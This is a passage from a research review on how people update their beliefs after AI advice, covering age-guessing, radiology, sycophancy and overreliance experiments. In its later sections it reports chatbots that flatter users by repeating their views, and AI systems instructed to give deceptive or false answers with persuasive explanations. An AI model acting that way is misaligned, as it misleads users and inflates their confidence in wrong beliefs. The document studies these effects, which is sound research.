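The contraction rule can make a confident person less sure when the AI agrees with them. A person at 95% who sees "Over 21" would move towards 85% and end at 92%. Inertial updating avoids this problem. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, treat a recommendation as a constraint on beliefs. "More likely Over 21" allows any probability of 50% or more. A person whose belief already meets the constraint keeps it, and anyone else adopts the closest belief that meets it.

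Their example with more than two possible outcomes is a patient whose treatment may bring no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. Suppose a doctor gives these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, and an AI reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. The doctor raises the combined probability of partial and complete improvement from 50% to 80% but keeps their ratio at 2 to 3, so the three probabilities become 20%, 32% and 48%.

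That version assumes complete trust in the source. In the weighted version, the person moves only part of the way to the constraint. After "Over 21", the rule is

belief after = w × belief before + (1 − w) × 50%, if the belief before was under 50%

belief after = belief before, otherwise

The estimate of w was 0.44, so people who disagreed with the AI moved 56% of the way to 50%. This value explains both why people didn't move when the AI agreed with them and why they moved a lot when it contradicted them. But the rule is incomplete, because it doesn't allow anyone who starts below 50% to end above it. Under this rule, disagreement with the AI would never change anyone's answer, and accuracy would not have risen by 4 points.

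A subjective version solves this by letting people infer a stronger claim from the recommendation. They may take "Over 21" to mean "at least 68% likely to be over 21", the estimate from the pooled data, and "Under 21" to mean "at most 41% likely to be over 21". The weight on the prior is then 0.59. The table shows each rule's predictions with the fitted numbers.

| Belief before and recommendation | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial (50% mark) | Inertial (subjective) | Reported |
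|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Over 21 | 10% | 27% | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| 45%, Over 21 | 62% | 57% | 48% | 54% | 53% |
| 55%, Under 21 | 40% | 46% | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| 97.6%, Under 21 | 91% | 78% | 71% | 74% | 78% |
| 95%, Over 21 | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% | about 95% |

The subjective version, which fits best, implies that moderately confident people underrely on the AI. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a person is over 21 and then sees the recommendation "Under 21". A Bayesian would fall to 37% and switch answers, but under the subjective version they fall only to 58% and keep their answer. They would switch only if they started below about 56%, whereas a Bayesian would switch from anything below 80%.

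### How much better the averaging rules fit

Kovach and colleagues compare the rules using a measure called completeness. A rule scores 0% if it predicts no better than assuming that nobody changes their belief, and 100% if it predicts as well as possible from the prior and the recommendation. The quasi-Bayesian rule scored 42%, contraction 91%, inertial updating 91% and its subjective version 95%.

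The gap looks smaller in percentage points of belief. On data held back from the fitting, the typical error was about 20 points for the quasi-Bayesian rule and 18 for the others. All of these rules leave most of the variation between reports unexplained, so they describe the average response much better than they predict a given person's response to a given face.

Flexibility doesn't explain the better fit of inertial updating, which has only one adjustable number, compared with three for the quasi-Bayesian rule. The researchers also tried the rules on artificial data in which people moved towards the recommendation in many different ways. Inertial updating fitted this data badly, so its success with real people was not guaranteed. Contraction, with four adjustable numbers, fitted almost any data in which a higher prior led to a higher final belief.

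Participants differed in how they updated. The quasi-Bayesian rule predicted 38% of them better than subjective inertial updating did. In a statistical model that allows for uncertainty about which rule fits each participant, the share was 32.5%. When the quasi-Bayesian rule was compared with contraction and the one-number inertial rule, it described the largest group, again 38%. The averages are therefore stronger evidence against the Bayesian form than the individual results are.

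### Could the participants still be Bayesian?

One defence is that people who report certainty may not be certain. Someone who drags the slider to 0% may only mean "very unlikely". This matters because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a belief of exactly 0%. A Bayesian who ended at 32% after "Over 21" would need to have started with a real belief of about 15%. People who reported 2.5% on average could conceivably have believed something like that.

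But the same defence fails in the middle of the scale. A Bayesian who ends at 53% after "Over 21" must have started at 29%, whereas these participants reported about 45%. For the defence to hold, people would have to overstate their confidence at the ends of the scale and understate it in the middle. Kovach and colleagues also refitted the quasi-Bayesian rule to allow for hidden beliefs less extreme than the reported ones, and the rule still came last.

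A deeper defence is that nobody knows how a Bayesian should have updated. The ratio of 2.75 assumes independence, which probably didn't hold, because participants and the AI agreed on 62.5% of faces and independence would give roughly 56%. A participant might also have had their own theory about which faces fool the AI. If we allow any such theory, every change from a belief strictly between 0% and 100% is consistent with Bayes' rule. Dominiak and colleagues prove more generally that essentially any way of updating counts as Bayesian if we place no limits on what people believe about how such messages arise.

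Kovach and colleagues respond that a theory this permissive makes only one prediction, that people at 0% or 100% stay there, and that this prediction is wrong. Their response works only if people who report certainty really are certain. Someone who exaggerates their certainty and has an unusual theory of the AI could still be Bayesian, and these data can't refute that. The researchers also tested a more specific version of the Bayesian theory by estimating from the data how often the AI gave each answer to people with a given prior, then applying Bayes' rule with those rates. This predicted reports slightly better than assuming independence did, but much worse than contraction or inertial updating.

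Participants also don't seem to have been Bayesians who gradually learned how good the AI was. Their use of it didn't change over the 160 rounds, and people who knew its accuracy from the start behaved no differently from those who didn't. Participants had little to learn from, since they never saw the right answers. Someone who feels sure that a face belongs to a teenager also has reason to think less of an AI that outputs "Over 21", so learning would tend to make people adjust their beliefs less than the AI's average accuracy suggests, not more.

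There was little evidence of this kind of learning. Participants changed their next report 11% of the time after rounds in which the AI contradicted their extreme belief and they hardly changed it, compared with 22% after other rounds. But the participants in those rounds were mostly people who seldom changed their reports anyway. When the researchers compared each participant's reports after those rounds with the same participant's reports after other rounds, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point.

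Kovach and colleagues don't claim to know why people update this way. A contradiction may attract attention, or it may lead someone to reconsider a first impression formed in a few seconds. In the second case, part of the large move at the extremes comes from participants correcting their own judgment, which the AI's answer only prompted them to do.

### The same advice from a human or an AI

Every recommendation came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a human's verdict differently. To compare the two, Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). Participants in that study judged when paintings were made, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. For each question, they chose between two options on a slider that also showed their confidence.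 They then saw advice labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, though the advice was identical under both labels. The researchers had built it from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts, and told everyone it was 80% accurate.

In the reanalysis, people with the same starting belief reported similar final beliefs under either label. The original study found a difference only in how often people changed their answers. With paintings, they did so 52% of the time when the advice carried the AI label and 46% when it carried the human label. The gap was also about 6 points for cities and incomes. For sarcasm, people changed their answers more often with the human label (40%) than with the AI label (34%). These differences matched participants' views of whether AI or humans would be better at each task. Among those who changed which option they favoured,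 Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference in how far they moved. A 6-point gap in how often people change their answers has little effect on the average belief, which may be why the two sets of results look so similar when plotted.

Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made even less difference to 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed their answers about 30% of the time with either label.

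People may still learn about AI and human advisers differently. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. Beliefs responded most strongly to past success when the forecaster was human. That experiment concerns trust in a source with a track record, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues measured how people used individual pieces of advice without feedback.

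People updated similarly under both labels, which mildly supports the comparison with the peer quizzes. Nothing here suggests that people use a different rule when the adviser is a machine. However, participants in this study saw the advice as a position on the slider, which showed a degree of confidence that a "yes" or "no" doesn't.

### Bare verdicts and explained answers

An answer like "More likely Over 21" comes with no reasons for a participant to examine. Chatbots usually give reasons, which can make a verdict more persuasive even when it is wrong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate statements before and after an AI labelled them true or false. When the AI mislabelled news headlines, people's beliefs moved further in the wrong direction if it also gave an explanation.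 The explanations came from GPT-3, a 2020 model, and the researchers had selected the better ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were right. People judged 57.3% of the answers correct when they saw only the answer, and 66.0% when they also saw an argument for it. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures are more favourable to the explanations than this conclusion, because acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers but only from about 54% to 58% for wrong ones. Each condition had only 25 people, too few to be confident in either interpretation.

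Reasons can also change confidence without changing the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and did not improve further after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. As in the age-guessing experiment, people fell well short of the AI's stated accuracy, which was again 76%.

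The result was different for verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, where readers could check the argument themselves. People who saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer agreed with it more often when it was right than people who saw only the answer (89% against 63%), and were more likely to reach the correct answer when it was wrong (48% against 28%). Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on this task but not on the other. An experiment that shows people only recommendations can measure how much weight they give an answer they can't check, but not how that weight changes once they can follow the reasoning.

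## When the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's own

In the age-guessing experiment, the AI's answers probably overlapped with what participants had already noticed, because both came from the same photographs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) study a similar overlap among radiologists reading chest X-rays. They conclude that the radiologists give the AI too little weight and mistakenly treat its evidence as independent of their own reading. People who underweight good advice still gain something from it, but counting the same evidence twice can leave them worse off than having no advice.

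### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues issued their paper in 2023 and revised it in August 2026. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used the records of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each of several conditions, which is more detailed than a "yes" or "no". Radiologists reported their own probabilities on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

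The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray.

To measure how a radiologist updates, the researchers needed to know what the radiologist believed about the same patient with and without the AI. But a radiologist who reads an X-ray twice may remember the first reading. So 33 radiologists in a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients' X-rays four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings. The gap seems to have been long enough, because their reports moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Another 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then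 with it. The remaining 159 never saw the same patient twice.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers also needed a substitute for the true diagnosis. They asked five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai to give a probability for every patient, using both the X-ray and the history. They counted the condition as present if the average was above 50%, so an "accurate" report in this experiment is one that agrees with those five experts.

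### Why a better AI did not help on average

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time. The best possible combination of the AI and a radiologist would have done so 88% of the time.

When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the average gap between their probability and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their reports came no closer to the experts' standard. Their average distance from that standard was 0.226 without the AI or the clinical history. The AI increased it by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the clinical history reduced it by 4%.

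The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on who sets the standard. When the researchers used the average of the other participants' unaided reports instead of the five experts, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. The average effect of AI assistance ranged from a very small improvement to a small loss, depending on the standard.

The average effect was about zero because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, but less accurate when it put the probability between 20% and 60%. Assistance also made radiologists who had been unsure more accurate, and made those who had been confident that a condition was absent less accurate. This last pattern is weaker evidence, because a radiologist who happens to be unusually confident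 on one reading will tend to be less confident on the next, with or without an AI. Grouping patients by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

A radiologist who followed Bayes' rule and understood the AI correctly would not lose accuracy, on average, from seeing any kind of prediction. At worst, the prediction would be useless and they would ignore it.

### Estimating how radiologists updated

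Agarwal and colleagues fitted the quasi-Bayesian rule, with exponent c on the AI's likelihood ratio and d on the radiologist's own odds. They knew the radiologist's own odds from the reading without the AI. The likelihood ratio was harder to estimate because it depended on what the radiologist had noticed in the X-ray, which nobody could observe.

They therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict the experts' standard from both the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. Dividing the model's odds by the radiologist's own odds gives a likelihood ratio that measures what the AI's prediction adds for someone who has already made that reading. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would instead use the likelihood ratio for someone who hasn't seen the X-ray. That ratio is the odds of the condition given only the AI's prediction, divided by the odds for an average patient.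 The method assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything their reading shares with the AI's.

The researchers then compared 11,420 pairs of reports, made with and without the AI, to see which likelihood ratio better explained the changes. The version that ignored the overlap fit clearly better, scoring 3 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, against 32 and 29 for two versions that accounted for the overlap. Its estimates were 0.26 for c and 0.88 for d. With c at 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by only 1.8. That value of c is well below the exponent of 0.51 in the age-guessing data, though the tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

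The clearest sign that radiologists neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own is that, on average, they raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. A Bayesian would have lowered them, and so would someone whose only error was giving the AI too little weight.

However, all three versions multiply odds, and the age-guessing data fitted averaging rules better. A radiologist who starts at 10% and takes some weighted average of that and an AI prediction of 40% would also raise their estimate, whatever they believed about overlap. So the comparison favours neglected overlap over the two alternatives but doesn't rule out other rules. The researchers did rule out the simpler possibility that radiologists report whichever probability is higher, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's was close to zero. They leave open whether radiologists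 depart from Bayes' rule or apply it with mistaken beliefs about the AI. The estimates also describe the group as a whole, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with assistance.

### Underweighting and double counting compared

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should be 31% sure the patient has the disease. An AI then answers "yes". It is right 80% of the time both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 for anyone who hasn't seen the image.

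The radiologist's updated belief should depend on what the AI responded to. The AI may have detected something unrelated to the shadow, or it may answer "yes" exactly when it detects the same shadow.

| The AI responds to | Radiologist alone | Correct belief after "yes" | Full weight, treated as independent | Half weight (c = 0.5), treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate feature | 31% | 64% | 64% | 47% |
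| The same shadow | 31% | 31% | 64% | 47% |

With a separate feature, a radiologist who gives the AI half weight ends up with a belief between their starting one and the correct one. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general result: if a person uses the right likelihood ratio given what they already know, keeps full weight on their own evidence (d = 1) and underweights the AI, then any decision they change is one a Bayesian would also have changed. They may miss part of the gain, but seeing the advice can't leave them worse off. The proof requires d to be exactly 1, so it applies only approximately to radiologists whose d was 0.88.

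If the AI's yes is based on the same shadow the radiologist has already seen, the radiologist's belief is already correct and should not change. Out of 1,000 patients, 260 have the shadow and 80 of those have the disease, or about 31%. A radiologist who recommends follow-up only above 50% recommends it for none of the 260 when working alone, and misses 80 cases. If they count the shadow twice, they recommend it for all 260, including 180 healthy people. If an unnecessary follow-up is as bad as a missed case, counting the shadow twice more than doubles the harm among these patients.

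Giving the AI little weight reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. The median radiologist in the experiment acted as though a false alarm was half as bad as a missed condition, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of the condition is above about 33%. Even with c at 0.26, the repeated evidence raises the estimate of the radiologist in the example from 31% to 39%, which changes the recommendation.

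When the overlap is partial, a person who ignores it can even update in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives scores instead of answers, and 30% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it get a middling score. By itself, a middling score doubles the odds of disease. But among patients with the shadow, most of those with the disease get a high score, and only 20% get a middling one, compared with 40% of those without the disease. For a radiologist who has seen the shadow, a middling score therefore halves the odds, and their belief should fall from 31% to 18%. If they ignore the overlap and double the odds, it rises to 47%.

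The researchers estimate that the two likelihood ratios pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of the radiologists' readings. In this group, reports were further from the experts' standard with the AI than without it. In another 25%, ignoring the overlap led to a move in the right direction that was too small, and the AI brought reports closer to the standard. In the remaining half, ignoring the overlap led to a move in the right direction that was too large, and reports again got somewhat worse. These changes almost exactly cancel out.

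### When a chatbot repeats the user's view

The radiologists' evidence overlapped with the AI's because both came from the same image. With a chatbot, the overlap can come from the conversation, since users often say what they think before they ask. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them "sycophancy". When a model agrees with a user for this reason, its answer partly repeats the user's opinion.

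Suppose a model's own answer is right 90% of the time, but half the time the model repeats the user's view instead, regardless of which answer is correct. A user who leans towards "yes" will then hear "yes" 95% of the time when "yes" is correct (50% from repetition plus 45% from the model's own answers) and 55% of the time when "no" is correct (50% plus 5%). The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. It would be 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, if the model always gave its own answer.

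When the model disagrees with the user, its answer is as strong evidence as it would be if the model never repeated the user's view. A user who favors "yes" hears "no" 45% of the time when "no" is correct and 5% of the time when "yes" is correct, which is still a ratio of 9. Repeating this user's view always produces a "yes", so every "no" is the model's own answer. The table shows what this means for users who are 70% sure of "yes" and are right 70% of the time.

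| The model repeats the user's view | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | Right answers if the user always accepts the model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 95% | 21% | 90% |
| Half the time | 1.7 | 80% | 21% | 80% |
| Nine times in ten | 1.1 | 72% | 21% | 72% |

Users who don't know about the repetition will treat the model's agreement as independent evidence and become 95% sure when they should be 80% sure. They would have answered "yes" anyway, so on a single yes/no question this kind of sycophancy doesn't make their answers worse than they would be without advice. But it does mean that the model corrects fewer mistakes, and it makes users too confident. The extra confidence can do harm later, for example if it stops someone from checking the answer or leads them to bet more on it.

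To discount a model's agreement correctly, users need to know how often it repeats their own views. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic but has to infer from the conversation how sycophantic it is. The user quickly detects extreme sycophancy, because the bot's replies follow whatever the user said, and becomes sceptical. Frequent errors unrelated to the user's views are harder to detect.

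### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how sycophantic advice affects people's choices. About 1,500 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and judging which of two bags a marble came from. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after chatting with an AI for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message told the AI which way they leaned.

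On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. For a second version, instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning, the figure was 77%. The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, all of which raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About three quarters of those models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot.

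Chatting with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chat. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly unchanged. If users had been taking the chatbot's support at face value, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected. Three of the 30 decisions had only two options, so random errors alone could bring the two groups closer together on those. When Conlon and Schwardmann used stated confidence instead of choices for those three decisions, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

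Their explanation is that users expect a chatbot to favour their side and mentally subtract the expected amount. In their model, the AI has some information about the best choice and shifts its message towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect and gives what remains a weight w. The gap between two users who lean in opposite directions then changes by

w × (2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − initial gap)

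The factor of 2 comes from the AI shifting one user's message up and the other's down. If the shift is as large as users expect, it cancels out, and the gap shrinks by w times its initial size. Under that assumption, the ordinary chatbot's result implies a w of about 21%. A chatbot that is more sycophantic than users expect narrows the gap less, as the second version did.

But the narrowing doesn't prove that users made this correction. By the same formula, people who expected no sycophancy would also converge, as long as the shift was less than half the initial gap. The researchers didn't measure what users expected. Their best evidence for a correction is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, perhaps because they knew better what to expect. But frequent users may also differ in other ways.

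People's use of individual arguments doesn't suggest a precise correction either. In the worked example above, disagreement deserves far more weight than agreement. In these chats, each additional supporting point was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing point with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. These are only correlations, and an argument isn't the same as a verdict, but they don't show that users treated opposing points as stronger evidence.

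Whether or not users corrected for it, the advice gave them useful information. More than a third of the considerations opposed the user's leaning. Choices converged more when the AI gave more checkable facts. On questions with a right answer, they also converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to that answer, and people who chatted with the ordinary version were more accurate than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that longer chats led to more convergence, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation for it.

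### Agreement that adds only confidence

The result can be very different when everything the AI provides depends on the user's guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and the AI gave them new sequences that fit the rule.

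Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" might then see 8-10-12. If the AI had picked this at random from all sequences of even numbers, it would be strong evidence for the guess, because few such sequences go up by exactly two. But if the AI picked it to match the guess, the person would have seen a similar example even if the guess was wrong. The example has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the agreement of Goldman's blind follower. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a Bayesian who mistakes such examples for random ones becomes increasingly confident without getting closer to the truth.

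When the AI presented random sequences, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 8.4% when it was instructed to match the participant's guess. The share was no higher, at 5.9%, with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot that had no instructions about which sequences to choose. That chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the chatbots designed to agree.

Studies of opinions also find effects on confidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so the study doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI was worse than no advice.

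In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each talk to one of four versions of a chatbot about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The chatbot's instructions ranged from putting accuracy before agreement to agreeing even at the expense of accuracy. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who talked to the accuracy-focused version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary chatbot. They also rated it as less respectful and less trustworthy, even though it was much better at sticking to correct answers when a user pushed back.

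## Experiments in which people accept or reject a chatbot's answer

When people report probabilities, they usually give an AI's answer too little weight, as the age-guessing and radiology experiments found. Experiments that record whether people accept a chatbot's answer seem to find the opposite, because participants often accept most of the wrong answers they read. Much of this conflict disappears once we consider how little the participants knew and what they could reasonably expect of the chatbot, but their confidence is harder to explain.

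### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always decline to give one. Some could also consult a chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so the chatbot got nearly all of them wrong.

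In the first experiment the chatbot answered live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments therefore showed one of three recorded answers to each question. In experiment 4, the answer appeared whether or not the participant asked for it. In the paid groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
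|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The best-known figures come from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people with AI declined 3% of questions, got 9% right and were 76% confident, compared with 44%, 27% and 30% for people without it. The refusal rates come from experiment 1b, the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from experiment 2, where people without AI declined only 17% of questions.

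The fall in accuracy shows that the chatbot stopped people from giving some correct answers they would otherwise have given. Access to it was assigned at random, so the two groups should have known equally much about the films, yet the group with access gave more answers and got fewer right. The chatbot must have prevented about two thirds of the correct answers that group would have given without it, or more if it also supplied a few correct ones. It may have supplied some, because the graders accepted one recorded answer that the turtle in *Momo* was green.

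Payment made people with access to the chatbot more careful. They consulted it slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2), and their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points. But they still did much worse than people without access. Under the payment rule in experiment 3, the average person with access would have lost 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without it.

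Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer makes people willing to respond when they are less certain. The results also fit a simpler account, in which people need as much certainty as before but believe the chatbot. In the unpaid groups a wrong guess carried no penalty, so anyone with a possible answer might as well give it. In the paid groups, answering was worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. Someone who expects the chatbot to be right more often than not should therefore stop saying "I don't know" as soon as they see its answer. The experiments don't distinguish between these accounts, and the researchers list trust in the AI as one possible mechanism.

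### Following right and wrong answers

The film chatbot was almost always wrong, so that study can't show whether people follow right answers more readily than wrong ones. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied their chatbot's accuracy. Their participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

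In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short justification. People with access opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

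The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Participants without AI were right 46% of the time. Those with access were right 71% of the time when the chatbot was set to be right, and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Assuming that access affected only the puzzles for which people opened the chat, we estimate that right advice corrected about 86% of the mistakes people would have made, and wrong advice led them to miss about 58% of the puzzles they would have got right. So people resisted wrong advice somewhat better when they could have solved the puzzle themselves, but they still got most of those puzzles wrong.

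Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but they count every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. Across their three experiments and a small online sample, people did this in 73% of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong. In 20% they overrode it and were right, and in 7% they overrode it and were still wrong. Because the measure doesn't record scrutiny, it includes people who read a faulty justification carefully and found it convincing, and leaves out people who copied a right answer without thinking.

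Trust in AI was the clearest predictor of who resisted the chatbot's wrong answers. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher on a trust scale had 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, while people one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of doing so. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they opened the chat, they were not reliably less likely to follow it.

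A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy but didn't reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. But they also solved more puzzles without AI (64% against 42%). When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than without AI, compared with 12 points lower in the control group. The same participants received both pay and feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

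In Møller, Pierri and colleagues' *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), 917 participants answered questions about short YouTube videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. They could watch the videos, and some could also ask Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. Those participants could therefore check the chatbot's answers directly. For one group, the chatbot was helpful for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third.

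When the assistant was deceptive, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points below people who had not watched it and had no AI. Among those who had watched it, accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 points. We would expect this pattern if people weigh the assistant against their own evidence, although participants chose what to watch, and those who watched more may have been more careful in general. The helpful assistant raised the accuracy of those who had not watched by 27 to 35 points. By the third round, they had good reason to expect right answers, but they could also have checked the video.

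### A yes/no experiment

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used yes/no questions, whereas the film questions, puzzles and video questions all asked people to type an answer. They recorded people's confidence before and after they saw a model's answer. They made the questions by combining facts from Wikipedia, so that models would have to reason instead of recalling their training data. In the main analysis, 1,161 people answered ten questions each. One group then saw only the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, a second also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group could revise their answers without seeing a model's.

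People who saw only the chatbot's answer went from 63% to 69% correct, while the control group hardly changed. The three models averaged about 70% on the pool of questions, so the people who saw the answer closed nearly all of their gap with the models. In the age-guessing experiment, people gained 4 points, but would have gained 14 by copying the AI.

Nearly all of the improvement came from people who had been unsure. Accuracy rose by 9 points on questions where their starting confidence was below the median and by about 2 points on the others, where confidence barely changed on average. Sun and colleagues describe the confident participants as seemingly immovable. This doesn't necessarily contradict the age-guessing data, where nearly certain people moved furthest when the AI contradicted them, because the two results measure different things. Those large moves seldom carried people past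 50%, so they would hardly show up in accuracy. Averaging confidence over agreement and disagreement can also hide rises and falls that cancel out.

### Reliance and beliefs about the AI's accuracy

If people follow a chatbot because they expect it to be right, their reliance should change with that expectation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Participants used the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. In each trial, people either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own.

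People relied on the AI more when they thought it was more accurate. Their own confidence mattered less, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it mattered at all after controlling for beliefs about the AI. After seeing the AI succeed or fail, people changed their estimate of its accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, as in *The Belief Update Gate*. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. They then see ten more, five of them right. Bayes' rule would lower their estimate to 60%, but a change half as large would lower it only to 65%.

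People who underweight evidence about an AI can therefore rely on it too much, because they keep accepting its answers when it turns out to be worse than they expected. They can also keep rejecting its answers for too long when it turns out to be better.

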